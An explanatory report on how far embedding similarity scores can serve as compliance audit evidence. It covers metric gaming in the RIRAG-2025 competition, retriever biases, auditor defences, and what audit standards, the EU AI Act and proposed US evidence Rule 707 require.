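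According to the team's 2022 slides, "correction" became 38 per cent less frequent after 2011, "restatement" 33 per cent and "misstatement" 18 per cent. These raw declines are weaker evidence than the comparison between companies, because the economy was also recovering from the financial crisis. The team found a similar pattern after Google released BERT in 2018. Companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative. BERT is much closer to an embedding model than a word list is, so the result suggests that companies can adapt to software that has no readable scoring rule.

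Download logs are a rough measure of machine readership. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) points out that the logs don't identify the person behind a request or any decision that followed, and that one analyst may use several addresses. The team partly addresses these problems by finding similar readability results with a second measure, the share of a company's stock held by investors with AI staff.

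More recent evidence suggests why and how companies might write for AI models. For *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, a team at USTP, an Austrian university of applied sciences, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 more than 2,500 questions about 20 listed companies in late 2025. The models drew on the companies' own content in 85 per cent of cases, so companies can partly influence the answers through their wording. DFIN, which sells filing services, already advises companies on this in *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). According to The Decoder, Barron's counted 208 US corporate documents containing a sentence pattern typical of ChatGPT in 2025, up from about 49 in 2023.

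None of this research looked at compliance policies. Investors reward a company with a higher share price, while a company with a high coverage score might win a contract or get a shorter audit. The incentive seems similar, but internal policies are rarely public, so researchers would have trouble measuring how much companies tailor them to the score.

### A compliance metric that rewarded copying

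There is a documented case of people gaming a score built for regulatory text. In a 2025 competition, teams built systems to answer questions about the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Task RIRAG-2025*, describe the results on 446 unseen questions. The organisers graded the answers with a metric called RePASs, which has three parts: how far the source passages support the answer ($E$), how far the answer contradicts them ($C$), and how many of their obligations it covers ($O$). The overall score is

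$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + O + 1}{3}$$

A team from Athens used the same component that RePASs uses to pick out obligations, then submitted those sentences as its answers. The team's paper, *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), calls the resulting score of 0.947 "dubiously high" because the system had copied its answers rather than written them.

| Submission | Support (E) | Contradiction (C) | Obligations covered (O) | RePASs |
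|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, written by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.310 | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| Athens team, best of its other submissions | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| Athens team, copied obligations | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Highest score in the competition | 0.987 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

Five submissions from three teams scored above 0.94, while no other team scored above 0.61. The organisers list an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the winning team's methods. The winner may therefore have copied its input too, though only the Athens team clearly reports doing so in its paper.

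RePASs measures support and contradiction rather than cosine similarity, because its designers wanted something better than a measure of resemblance. Copied text still scored well, because every sentence supports itself and few contradict themselves. A more sophisticated comparison of two texts therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The designers had also tested the metric on answers from regulatory experts. *RIRAG* (2024) reports that these answers scored 0.81 and concludes that RePASs "aligns well with expert judgments". But the experts were trying to answer the questions, not to raise the score. A metric can work well on such answers and still fail on text written to score well. The same can happen with compliance tools. A tool whose scores match expert judgments on a company's old policies may not match them on the policies the company writes after seeing its first score.

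Copying in the competition was in one respect less bad than it looks, because a direct quotation may be a good answer for someone who asks what the rules require. A copied rule with no owner and no date is much less useful in a company's policy, which is supposed to state what that company will do.

### What retrieval models reward

A document can get an undeservedly high score without copying a control. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* tested search models on pairs of passages that differed in one respect at a time, using 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. The models gave higher scores to passages that used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" rather than "United States" when the question said "US". They also scored passages higher if they were short, gave the answer near the start, or repeated the name in the question. In a compliance tool, the same biases would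 probably raise the scores of documents with these features.

| The model favours | Text that gains | Text that may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | A policy in the standard's own terms | A policy that uses the company's names for its systems and jobs |
| Short passages | A bare statement of the duty | The same statement with its procedure and exceptions |
| Early positions | A purpose statement at the top of a section | A duty set out further down |
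| Repetition | Text that names its subject many times | Text that names it once |

The preference for short passages is especially awkward for auditors. Suppose a copied control has the embedding (1, 0), and the company adds the reviewer's name, the date of the last review and the place where it keeps the records. If these details add a part of length $x$ at a right angle to the control, the embedding becomes $(1, x)$ and the score falls to

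$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + x^2}}$$

The score is 0.89 when $x$ is 0.5 and 0.71 when $x$ is 1, and the second score is below the 0.75 threshold in *Policy Central*. Real embeddings don't combine this simply, and the details are partly about access reviews, so the loss would usually be smaller. But the company still loses points for making its policy more useful to an auditor.

The preferences are most damaging in combination. In another test, eight models chose between a passage with the answer surrounded by unrelated sentences and a passage that combined several of the favoured features but had no answer. Each model chose the passage with the answer in only 1 to 20 of the 250 cases (0.4 to 8.0 per cent). The researchers made these pairs as hard as possible, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary documents, but documents written for a scorer aren't ordinary either. When the other features were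 equal, the stronger models did prefer passages that contained the answer.

Most of those models are several years old. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent ones on 310 datasets in ten languages and found that many still favoured certain positions. Most favoured the start of a document, though one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured the end. The team compared only documents of similar length, so a general weakness with long texts doesn't fully explain the effect, which grew as documents got longer. Tools that give a whole policy one embedding are therefore most at risk. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that the first segment of a long document can dominate its embedding and make later segments very hard to find by search. Cutting the policy into short chunks should help, although a clause's score may still depend on where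 it falls in its chunk.

The models seem to learn much of this position bias from their training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on questions whose answers were always at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or spread evenly through it. Each model came to favour the position it had seen in training, probably because position can help a model separate right texts from wrong ones during contrastive training. In MS MARCO, which builders also use for training, the relevant text tends to come early.

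Training the models on answers spread evenly through the text reduced their sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 per cent. When all the training answers came at the beginning, ModernBERT-base's search quality was 43 per cent lower at the worst position than at the best. With evenly spread answers, the gap was only 9 per cent, and average quality rose slightly. An audit team usually can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can move a clause from the start of a chunk to the end and see how much the score changes.

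### Testing the defences

An auditor who suspects that a company wrote its policy to score well can flag near-copies of the control, score the policy against an unpublished paraphrase of the control, require specific details, or ask for records of the reviews. The table shows how these checks would probably work on four versions of the access policy, assuming the company hasn't forged any records.

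| Policy | Near-copy flag | Secret paraphrase | Required details | Operating records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the control; no reviews happen | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| LLM rewords the control; no reviews happen | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| LLM adds an invented owner and date; no reviews happen | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Copies the control and adds true details; reviews happen | False alarm | Passes | Passes | Passes |

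**Near-copy flags** are easy to generate, since software only has to look for long runs of shared words. But they also catch honest companies that follow the standard's wording, and an LLM can reword a copied control in seconds. Gokhan and colleagues propose penalties for verbatim text in future competitions, along with similarity thresholds. In a compliance tool, a similarity threshold would create an odd incentive. If a score of 0.80 counted as coverage and 0.98 as suspicious, the safest policy would resemble the control closely but not too closely. The flag is more useful as a guide to reading, because an auditor can cross out the copied text and see what, if anything, the company decided for itself.

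Scoring documents against secret paraphrases of the controls is a weaker defense than it sounds. A copied control has the same embedding as the original, so it scores exactly as well against the paraphrase as the original does, and with a good embedding model that score will be high. Paraphrases should work better against padding that scores well because of a few exact terms. There is a good argument for secrecy, since companies changed their wording only after Loughran and McDonald's list became public. But secrecy removes one of the main advantages of similarity scores, which is that anyone can rerun the calculation. An auditor could compromise by publishing the paraphrases after each audit and writing new ones for the next. Someone would have to check each paraphrase by hand, since one that drops the control's "must" can still have almost the same embedding.

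**Required details** are more promising. A policy would have to name the reviewer, the date of the last review and the record that proves it happened. An LLM can invent all three, but the company would then be making false statements that an auditor might expose with one phone call. The auditor should collect these details in separate fields and check them directly, because embedding models distinguish numbers poorly.

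Some evidence from financial reporting supports this approach. Cao, Liang and Moon (2023), in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, argue that machine readers encourage spin in language, which is hard to verify, but discourage false figures in accounts, which are easier to check. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with a 10 per cent fall in a machine-learning model's estimate of restatement risk and a 31 per cent fall in the chance of being rated high-risk.

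Those estimates could reflect gaming if companies had only learned to look safe to such models, but actual misstatements also became less common. Researchers can count only the misstatements that are discovered, and more machine readers should help find more of them, so a fall in the count is fairly persuasive. The result may not apply to compliance, since an access policy has few figures to cross-check and no hedge funds looking for errors in it.

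Companies can also respond by saying less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a model in which companies withhold more information as investors rely more on AI, partly because the AI sometimes makes things up, which helps disguise a company's silence. Fixed fields make omissions harder to hide, because an empty box for the date of the last review is easy to notice.

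The check of operating records is the only one in the table that catches all three companies that do no reviews, and the only one that doesn't depend on how well someone wrote the policy.

### Whether readers do any better

Defenders of similarity scores can fairly reply that polished documents also mislead people and LLM judges. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a business-school commentary, warns that AI drafting can give companies "better-looking documents and weaker signals", with fluent text that is less sensitive to what has changed.

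*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* found that search models ranked a passage containing a plausible false answer above the passage containing the true one in every case. It then asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions, giving them different passages. GPT-4o was right 93.6 per cent of the time when it had the passage with the true answer. With the false passage, the models' accuracy was about a third lower than with no passage at all.

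The result for passages with no answer is more encouraging. Although search models had strongly preferred these passages, the passages made the LLMs only slightly less accurate than they were with no passage, partly because an LLM sometimes replied that the document didn't provide the information. So an LLM judge may notice that a padded policy never states who reviews access, even when the similarity score is high. It is much less likely to notice that a clear statement is false. The test used models from 2024, so it may underestimate how well current LLMs would do. Its questions had one-word or one-phrase answers, so it may also underestimate how hard it is to judge a real policy.

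There is less evidence about human reviewers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues' slides cite a 2020 study by Hu and Song, who found that venture capitalists were more likely to invest when a founder's pitch sounded more positive or excited. This suggests presentation influences experienced judges, though better founders may also give better pitches. Investors hearing a pitch are also in a different position from auditors reading a policy.

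The reply is a good argument against treating a reviewer's approval of a document as proof, but a weaker one for relying on the score instead. A reviewer who finds the recruitment company's policy suspiciously polished can ask the named owner which accounts lost access last quarter.

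## What audit standards and courts require of such a score

Auditors have general rules for deciding how much a document, an interview or a system log can prove. None of the audit standards in this section mentions embedding similarity scores, and neither does the EU's AI Act, so an auditor who wants to use a score has to work out how these general rules apply to it.

### Relevance, reliability and quantity

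PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard for companies listed in the United States, has some of the most detailed rules. It requires evidence to be sufficient, relevant and reliable. The standard covers financial statements and the controls behind them, so it usually wouldn't apply to the recruitment company's access reviews, but an auditor of those reviews faces the same questions about evidence.

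The relevance of audit evidence depends partly on whether the auditor's procedure tests the control directly. Computing the cosine similarity between a policy and a control doesn't test whether the quarterly reviews took place or whether accounts were removed. Relevance also depends on timing, because a policy approved in January can't show what happened in October, and on the level of detail. A figure of 50 per cent coverage doesn't identify which controls are missing.

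Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and the policy is an internal document no matter who scores it. An auditor who runs the embedding model personally can be more confident that the score was calculated correctly, but this doesn't make the policy itself more reliable.

Under AS 1105, auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. If one similarity score of 0.82 is poor evidence that reviews happen, forty such scores are too. Running several embedding models can show that a result isn't a quirk of one model, but they all process the same policy, so their agreement doesn't show that the reviews happen.

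If the company runs the tool and hands over the result, the score is "information produced by the company". The auditor should then test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and decide whether the score is precise enough. For a coverage figure, the auditor would check that the tool had processed every current policy and rerun some of the scores. The completeness check matters because software can lose documents while loading them, as happened in an early test of *Policy Central*.

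Under AS 1105, questioning staff is also not enough, by itself, to support a conclusion that a control is effective. A similarity score is probably not enough either, because the system's owner may have written the policy it is based on, and an auditor can't clarify a score by asking follow-up questions.

Another part of the standard allows auditors to test every item in a population when they can automate the test effectively. The population here is every occurrence of the control, which means the four quarterly reviews. The tool scores all 300 chunks of the company's policies but examines none of those reviews, so it does not qualify. A script that compared each quarter's list of unneeded accounts with the access logs would be a much better candidate.

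Under the rules on selection, auditors also can't project results to the whole population when they pick items for a particular characteristic. Reading the five chunks with the highest cosine scores is this kind of selection, so it can establish that the policies contain a quarterly-review clause, but not that the other 295 chunks contain no exceptions. Audit evidence includes information that contradicts the company's claims, so the auditor can't ignore those chunks.

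The PCAOB amended AS 1105 because auditors were using more software to analyse data. PCAOB staff say the amendments should make it less likely that an auditor who uses such software signs a report without enough evidence. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for many companies the 2026 audit is the first under the new text. The Federal Register (2024) lists the changes, including more emphasis on controls over information technology and on the level of detail.

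Another change concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor should understand where the information came from and what the company did with it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over how the company handled it. This could plausibly apply to a score that a vendor calculates and the company forwards. Passing either test would support the conclusion that the company hadn't altered the score, but not that the score measured compliance.

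Many auditors outside the United States follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its current evidence standard, ISA 500, also requires auditors to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence and to consider the relevance and reliability of the information they use. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements for evaluating it. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a late 2027 target for the final text. The board has chosen principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standard is unlikely to specify an acceptable cosine similarity score.

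The IAASB is also publishing guides to AI tools in auditing. *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* reports that the first is available, the rest should follow in 2027, and none adds new requirements. A summary of the board's discussions with interested groups (IAASB, 2026) lists what they expect of such tools, including openness about limitations, evaluation of outputs and "sufficient explainability for the tool's intended use". By that last standard, the amount of explanation needed depends on how the auditor uses the score. An auditor who uses it to choose what to read can justify the choice by pointing to the passage, but one who records 0.82 as a finding has to explain what 0.82 means.

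### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST SP 800-53A gives procedures for checking each control in NIST's control catalogue. It divides a control into statements, and the assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". One of the statements for AC-2 is that the organisation reviews accounts at the interval it has set.

Assessors have three methods: they examine documents, records and systems; interview people; and test whether processes and mechanisms behave as expected. At the recruitment company, an assessor might examine the records of the four reviews, ask the system's owner how they decide that someone no longer needs access, and try to sign in with an account that should have been closed.

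Computing a similarity score could count as examination, since NIST's definition of that method includes analysing documents. It is not an interview or a test of the control. But examining a policy supports claims only about the policy, whether a person or a program does the examining. The table shows what each kind of evidence would allow the assessor to conclude. The same limits follow from AS 1105 and ISA 500.

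| Evidence | Strongest claim it could reasonably support |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.82 | The policy shares the control's subject |
| The matching passage, after an assessor has read it | The policy states the requirement |
| The full procedure, plus an interview with the reviewer | The control is well designed |
| The record of the first review and the account list behind it | The company has put the control in place |
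| Four dated records that agree with the access logs, and one review repeated by the assessor | The control operates effectively |

A team with good local test results could argue that a very high score also supports the claim that the policy states the requirement. The team would be inferring this from the test results, and the assessor could check the claim in a minute by reading the passage.

### ISO certification and the EU's AI Act

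Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not any one system. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, and an accredited body typically certifies an organisation for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for these bodies, including requirements for their auditors' competence.

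Certification audits of management systems have two stages. In the first, auditors review the documentation and decide whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In the second, they use interviews, observation and records to evaluate whether the organisation has implemented the system and whether it is effective. A similarity search could save time in the document review, but in the second stage it could at most help auditors find the right records.

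The AI Act regulates systems and the companies that supply or use them. It lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, so the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. Providers of hiring systems do this themselves, without an outside body. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match that documentation.

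A similarity score could help with only one part of this work, finding the sections of the documentation that deal with each requirement. The provider also has to compare the documentation with what its engineers did, and the Act's text doesn't help with that. If the recruitment company bought its model, the vendor would carry out the assessment, and the company would have a user's duties, such as arranging human oversight and keeping logs.

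Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, stress that the Act requires providers to demonstrate compliance, not just claim it. They give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk obligations, as some compliance material still does, but EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone it. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

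An ISO certificate doesn't establish conformity with the Act, because it covers a company's management system and not the products the company sells. A company could run an excellent management system and still sell a hiring tool that breaches the law. A cosine of 0.9 between an ISO clause and an article of the Act means the two passages are worth comparing, but the company can't use the certificate as proof that it meets the article.

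### NIST's draft on AI-assisted mappings

The closest official guidance is NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (SP 1353, 2026). CSF stands for Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's list of security outcomes that an organisation should aim for. The guide is a draft that NIST released in August, with comments open until 15 October (announced in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Analysis and Reporting*).

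The guide contains prompts for comparing an organisation's documents with the framework, along with the files of a fictitious bank to practise on. In its glossary, mappings made with AI's help have the status "Proposed / Derived" until an expert validates them. NIST warns that the guide's three use cases "are not prescriptive assessment or assurance methodologies". An organisation that follows them closely will have a draft for its experts to review, and shouldn't present it as an audit result.

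One prompt has the model list current policies and current practices in separate columns, then identify each practices entry that rests on "documented process rather than observed practice". At the recruitment company, this would flag "access reviewed quarterly" if the model had taken it from the policy. Another prompt instructs the model not to assign maturity scores or infer anything beyond the documents.

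NIST also recommends that mappings keep their identifiers, sources and status, so that nobody uses an unsupported one without review. If someone copies an unreviewed mapping into a spreadsheet without its "Proposed" label, a company may claim credit under a second standard that no expert has compared with the first.

The guide covers generative AI and doesn't discuss embeddings, and some of its warnings don't apply to them. A cosine similarity score can't contain an invented policy. It is also repeatable, whereas NIST cautions that generative AI output may vary.

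The case for expert validation is at least as strong for embeddings as for LLMs, because an LLM can quote the passage it relied on and name what is missing, while a cosine score gives the expert no reasons to check. It seems sensible to label every mapping that rests on similarity "Proposed / Derived" too, but NIST hasn't said so.

### When courts accepted machine ranking

Supporters of similarity search have a good precedent in American civil lawsuits. Before trial, each side must search its documents, which may number in the millions, and hand over the relevant ones in a process called discovery. In 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the use of ranking software in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a New York sex discrimination case with about three million emails. It appears to have been the first such approval in a US court opinion.

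The lawyers were to label a sample of emails as relevant or irrelevant. The software would learn from the labels and rank the remaining emails, and the lawyers would correct it over several rounds. The defendant agreed to show the other side the emails used for training, including the irrelevant ones. At the end, its lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected.

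In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck treated it as settled that courts will let a party use ranking software if it wants to, and the English High Court approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). But in *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), a federal court in Nevada refused to let an insurer use ranking software after it had agreed to a different review method and then switched without permission. The judge objected to the insurer's lack of openness and cooperation, so the software's reputation was evidently not enough without an open process.

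The comparison with compliance tools is imperfect, because the software in these cases was trained on lawyers' decisions about documents in the same lawsuit. An off-the-shelf embedding model used to compare a policy with a control has not been trained on the auditor's decisions. A lawsuit also has an opponent who wants to find the missing documents, a role that nobody fills in an audit unless the auditor does.

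A bigger difference is that the software in *Da Silva Moore* was used to find documents, not to prove facts. The plaintiffs objected that nobody had shown it to be reliable under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence. Judge Peck answered that the rule governs evidence at trial, and nobody was offering the software's results as evidence. An email's admissibility would depend on the email itself, not on how the lawyers had found it.

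An auditor can make the same argument about a clause at the top of a ranked list, since anyone can read the clause and judge it. The argument doesn't work when the auditor offers the 0.82 itself as proof that the company meets the requirement, because the reliability of the method that produced the score then becomes a central question.

### What a random sample can rule out

The check on rejected documents is easy to copy in an audit. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the rejected documents is relevant. If the collection is large, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest fraction that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set this chance to 5 per cent:

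$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen rejected documents and finds none relevant, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of all the rejected documents are relevant. When the sample contains no relevant documents, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. Finding one relevant document in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to 1.6 per cent, and finding two would raise it to 2.1 per cent.

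This limit is a share of the rejected documents, but it is easily misread as a share of the relevant ones. If the software rejected 100,000 documents, up to about 990 relevant ones could remain among them. Lawyers who had already found 9,000 relevant documents would then have at least 90 per cent of the total, while lawyers who had found only 500 might have as little as a third.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises every relevant document in it. A reviewer who notices only 80 per cent of the relevant documents can rule out only shares above about 1.2 per cent. Reading the 300 highest-scoring rejected documents, rather than a random 300, may be a good way to find more relevant text, but the formula wouldn't apply to the result.

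Sampling works well in lawsuits because parties only have to make a reasonable and proportionate search, and missing a few emails is usually tolerable. But an auditor may be looking for a single clause. If the recruitment company's clause on suppliers' logins is among the 295 chunks the auditor hasn't read, a random sample of 100 has only a 34 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would need to read 281 chunks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so it makes more sense to read all 295.

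Reading every section is harder in a library like the police department's, which has nearly 20,000. If a sample of 300 contained no relevant sections, the rest could still include almost 200, so the auditor couldn't use the sample to claim that no exception exists. The auditor could report how many relevant sections could remain, or take a larger sample from the policies most likely to contain exceptions.

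### Offering the score as proof in court

Suppose applicants whose CVs were stolen sue the recruitment company, and the company offers its score of 0.82 as evidence that it controlled access properly. If an expert witness relied on the score, Rule 702 would apply, and the company would have to show that the method was reliable and that the expert had applied it reliably to the case.

The rules are less clear if no expert testifies. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Bellin thinks that American evidence rules can mostly handle AI, but he sees a gap when ordinary witnesses report its output. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A compliance manager who testifies to a score read off a dashboard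 would raise the same problem.

A proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. As an example of the problem, it describes software that compares two works of art for similarity, which closely resembles a policy-matching tool. When AI output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, whoever offers it would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions. The output must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain the system.

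The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge should consider. A similarity score would do well on some of these points, because the company could keep complete records and an opponent with the same model could reproduce the score. Other points are harder to meet. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which a high rank on a general leaderboard wouldn't show. The note also warns against using a system for purposes its makers didn't intend, and many embedding models were built for search.

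Judges would usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but they could accept one if validation studies showed a low error rate. A similarity score could therefore qualify in principle, if someone had tested it on enough policies and shown that it identified the ones that met the requirement. It might still fail the condition about helping the jury, because jurors could read the policy and the control themselves. If the dispute is about whether the reviews took place, the access logs would be far better evidence.

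Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The public comment period ended in February 2026. In May the advisory committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it for more comments until it had consulted technology experts. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee that oversees it took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

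*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, the draft rule is useful mainly as a list of questions a sceptical judge might ask.

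### The record to keep

An auditor who has used a similarity score should be able to answer those questions from the audit file. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues offer a useful example, although they record measurements of AI systems rather than comparisons of texts. They extend OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for controls and assessment results, with 16 fields, including the threshold, the reason for choosing it and the evaluation method. Their software also stores a hash of each data file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

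The field for justifying the threshold is particularly useful. In one example, the team tests a credit-scoring model for gender bias with a threshold of 0.80 and cites the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. No regulator has published a comparable rule for cosine similarity, so an auditor who uses a threshold of 0.75 can justify it only by showing how well it separates sufficient passages from insufficient ones in text like the company's.

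The same example shows why a record should contain more than "pass" or "fail". The team's results table lists the gender ratio as 0.818, which passes. But the text reports rates of 27.68 per cent for men and 35.16 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The figures may come from different subsets or definitions. Readers can at least ask about the discrepancy because the team published both sets of figures.

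Estimating error rates also requires enough labelled examples. If a tool wrongly passes none of 20 insufficient passages, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same formula as before. The auditor would need 59 such passages without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 5 per cent. The passages should include near misses, such as policies that require only a yearly review.

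For the recruitment company, the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The policies state the access-review requirement |
| Texts | Versions and hashes of the control and every policy; 300 chunks, none blank |
| Model | Name, exact version and similarity formula |
| Chunking | 200 words with a 50-word overlap; no text added |
| Baseline | Unrelated passages average 0.31; policies with a yearly review average 0.74 |
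| Threshold | 0.75, chosen on labelled passages before anyone scored these policies |
| Errors on local labelled data | Missed 4 of 60 sufficient passages; wrongly passed 22 of 80 insufficient ones |
| Check for missed text | Reviewer read the remaining 295 chunks and found the clause on suppliers' logins |
| Reviewer's decision | Requirement stated, but the procurement policy conflicts with it; name, date and passages read |
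| Evidence of operation | Four review records and the matching access logs, requested but not yet received |

With these error rates, the tool would wrongly pass more than a quarter of the insufficient passages. That many errors could be acceptable in a tool that helps choose what to read, but far too many in one that marks controls as covered without a reviewer. The auditor should also save the embeddings and scores themselves, because the vendor may retire the model before anyone questions the audit.
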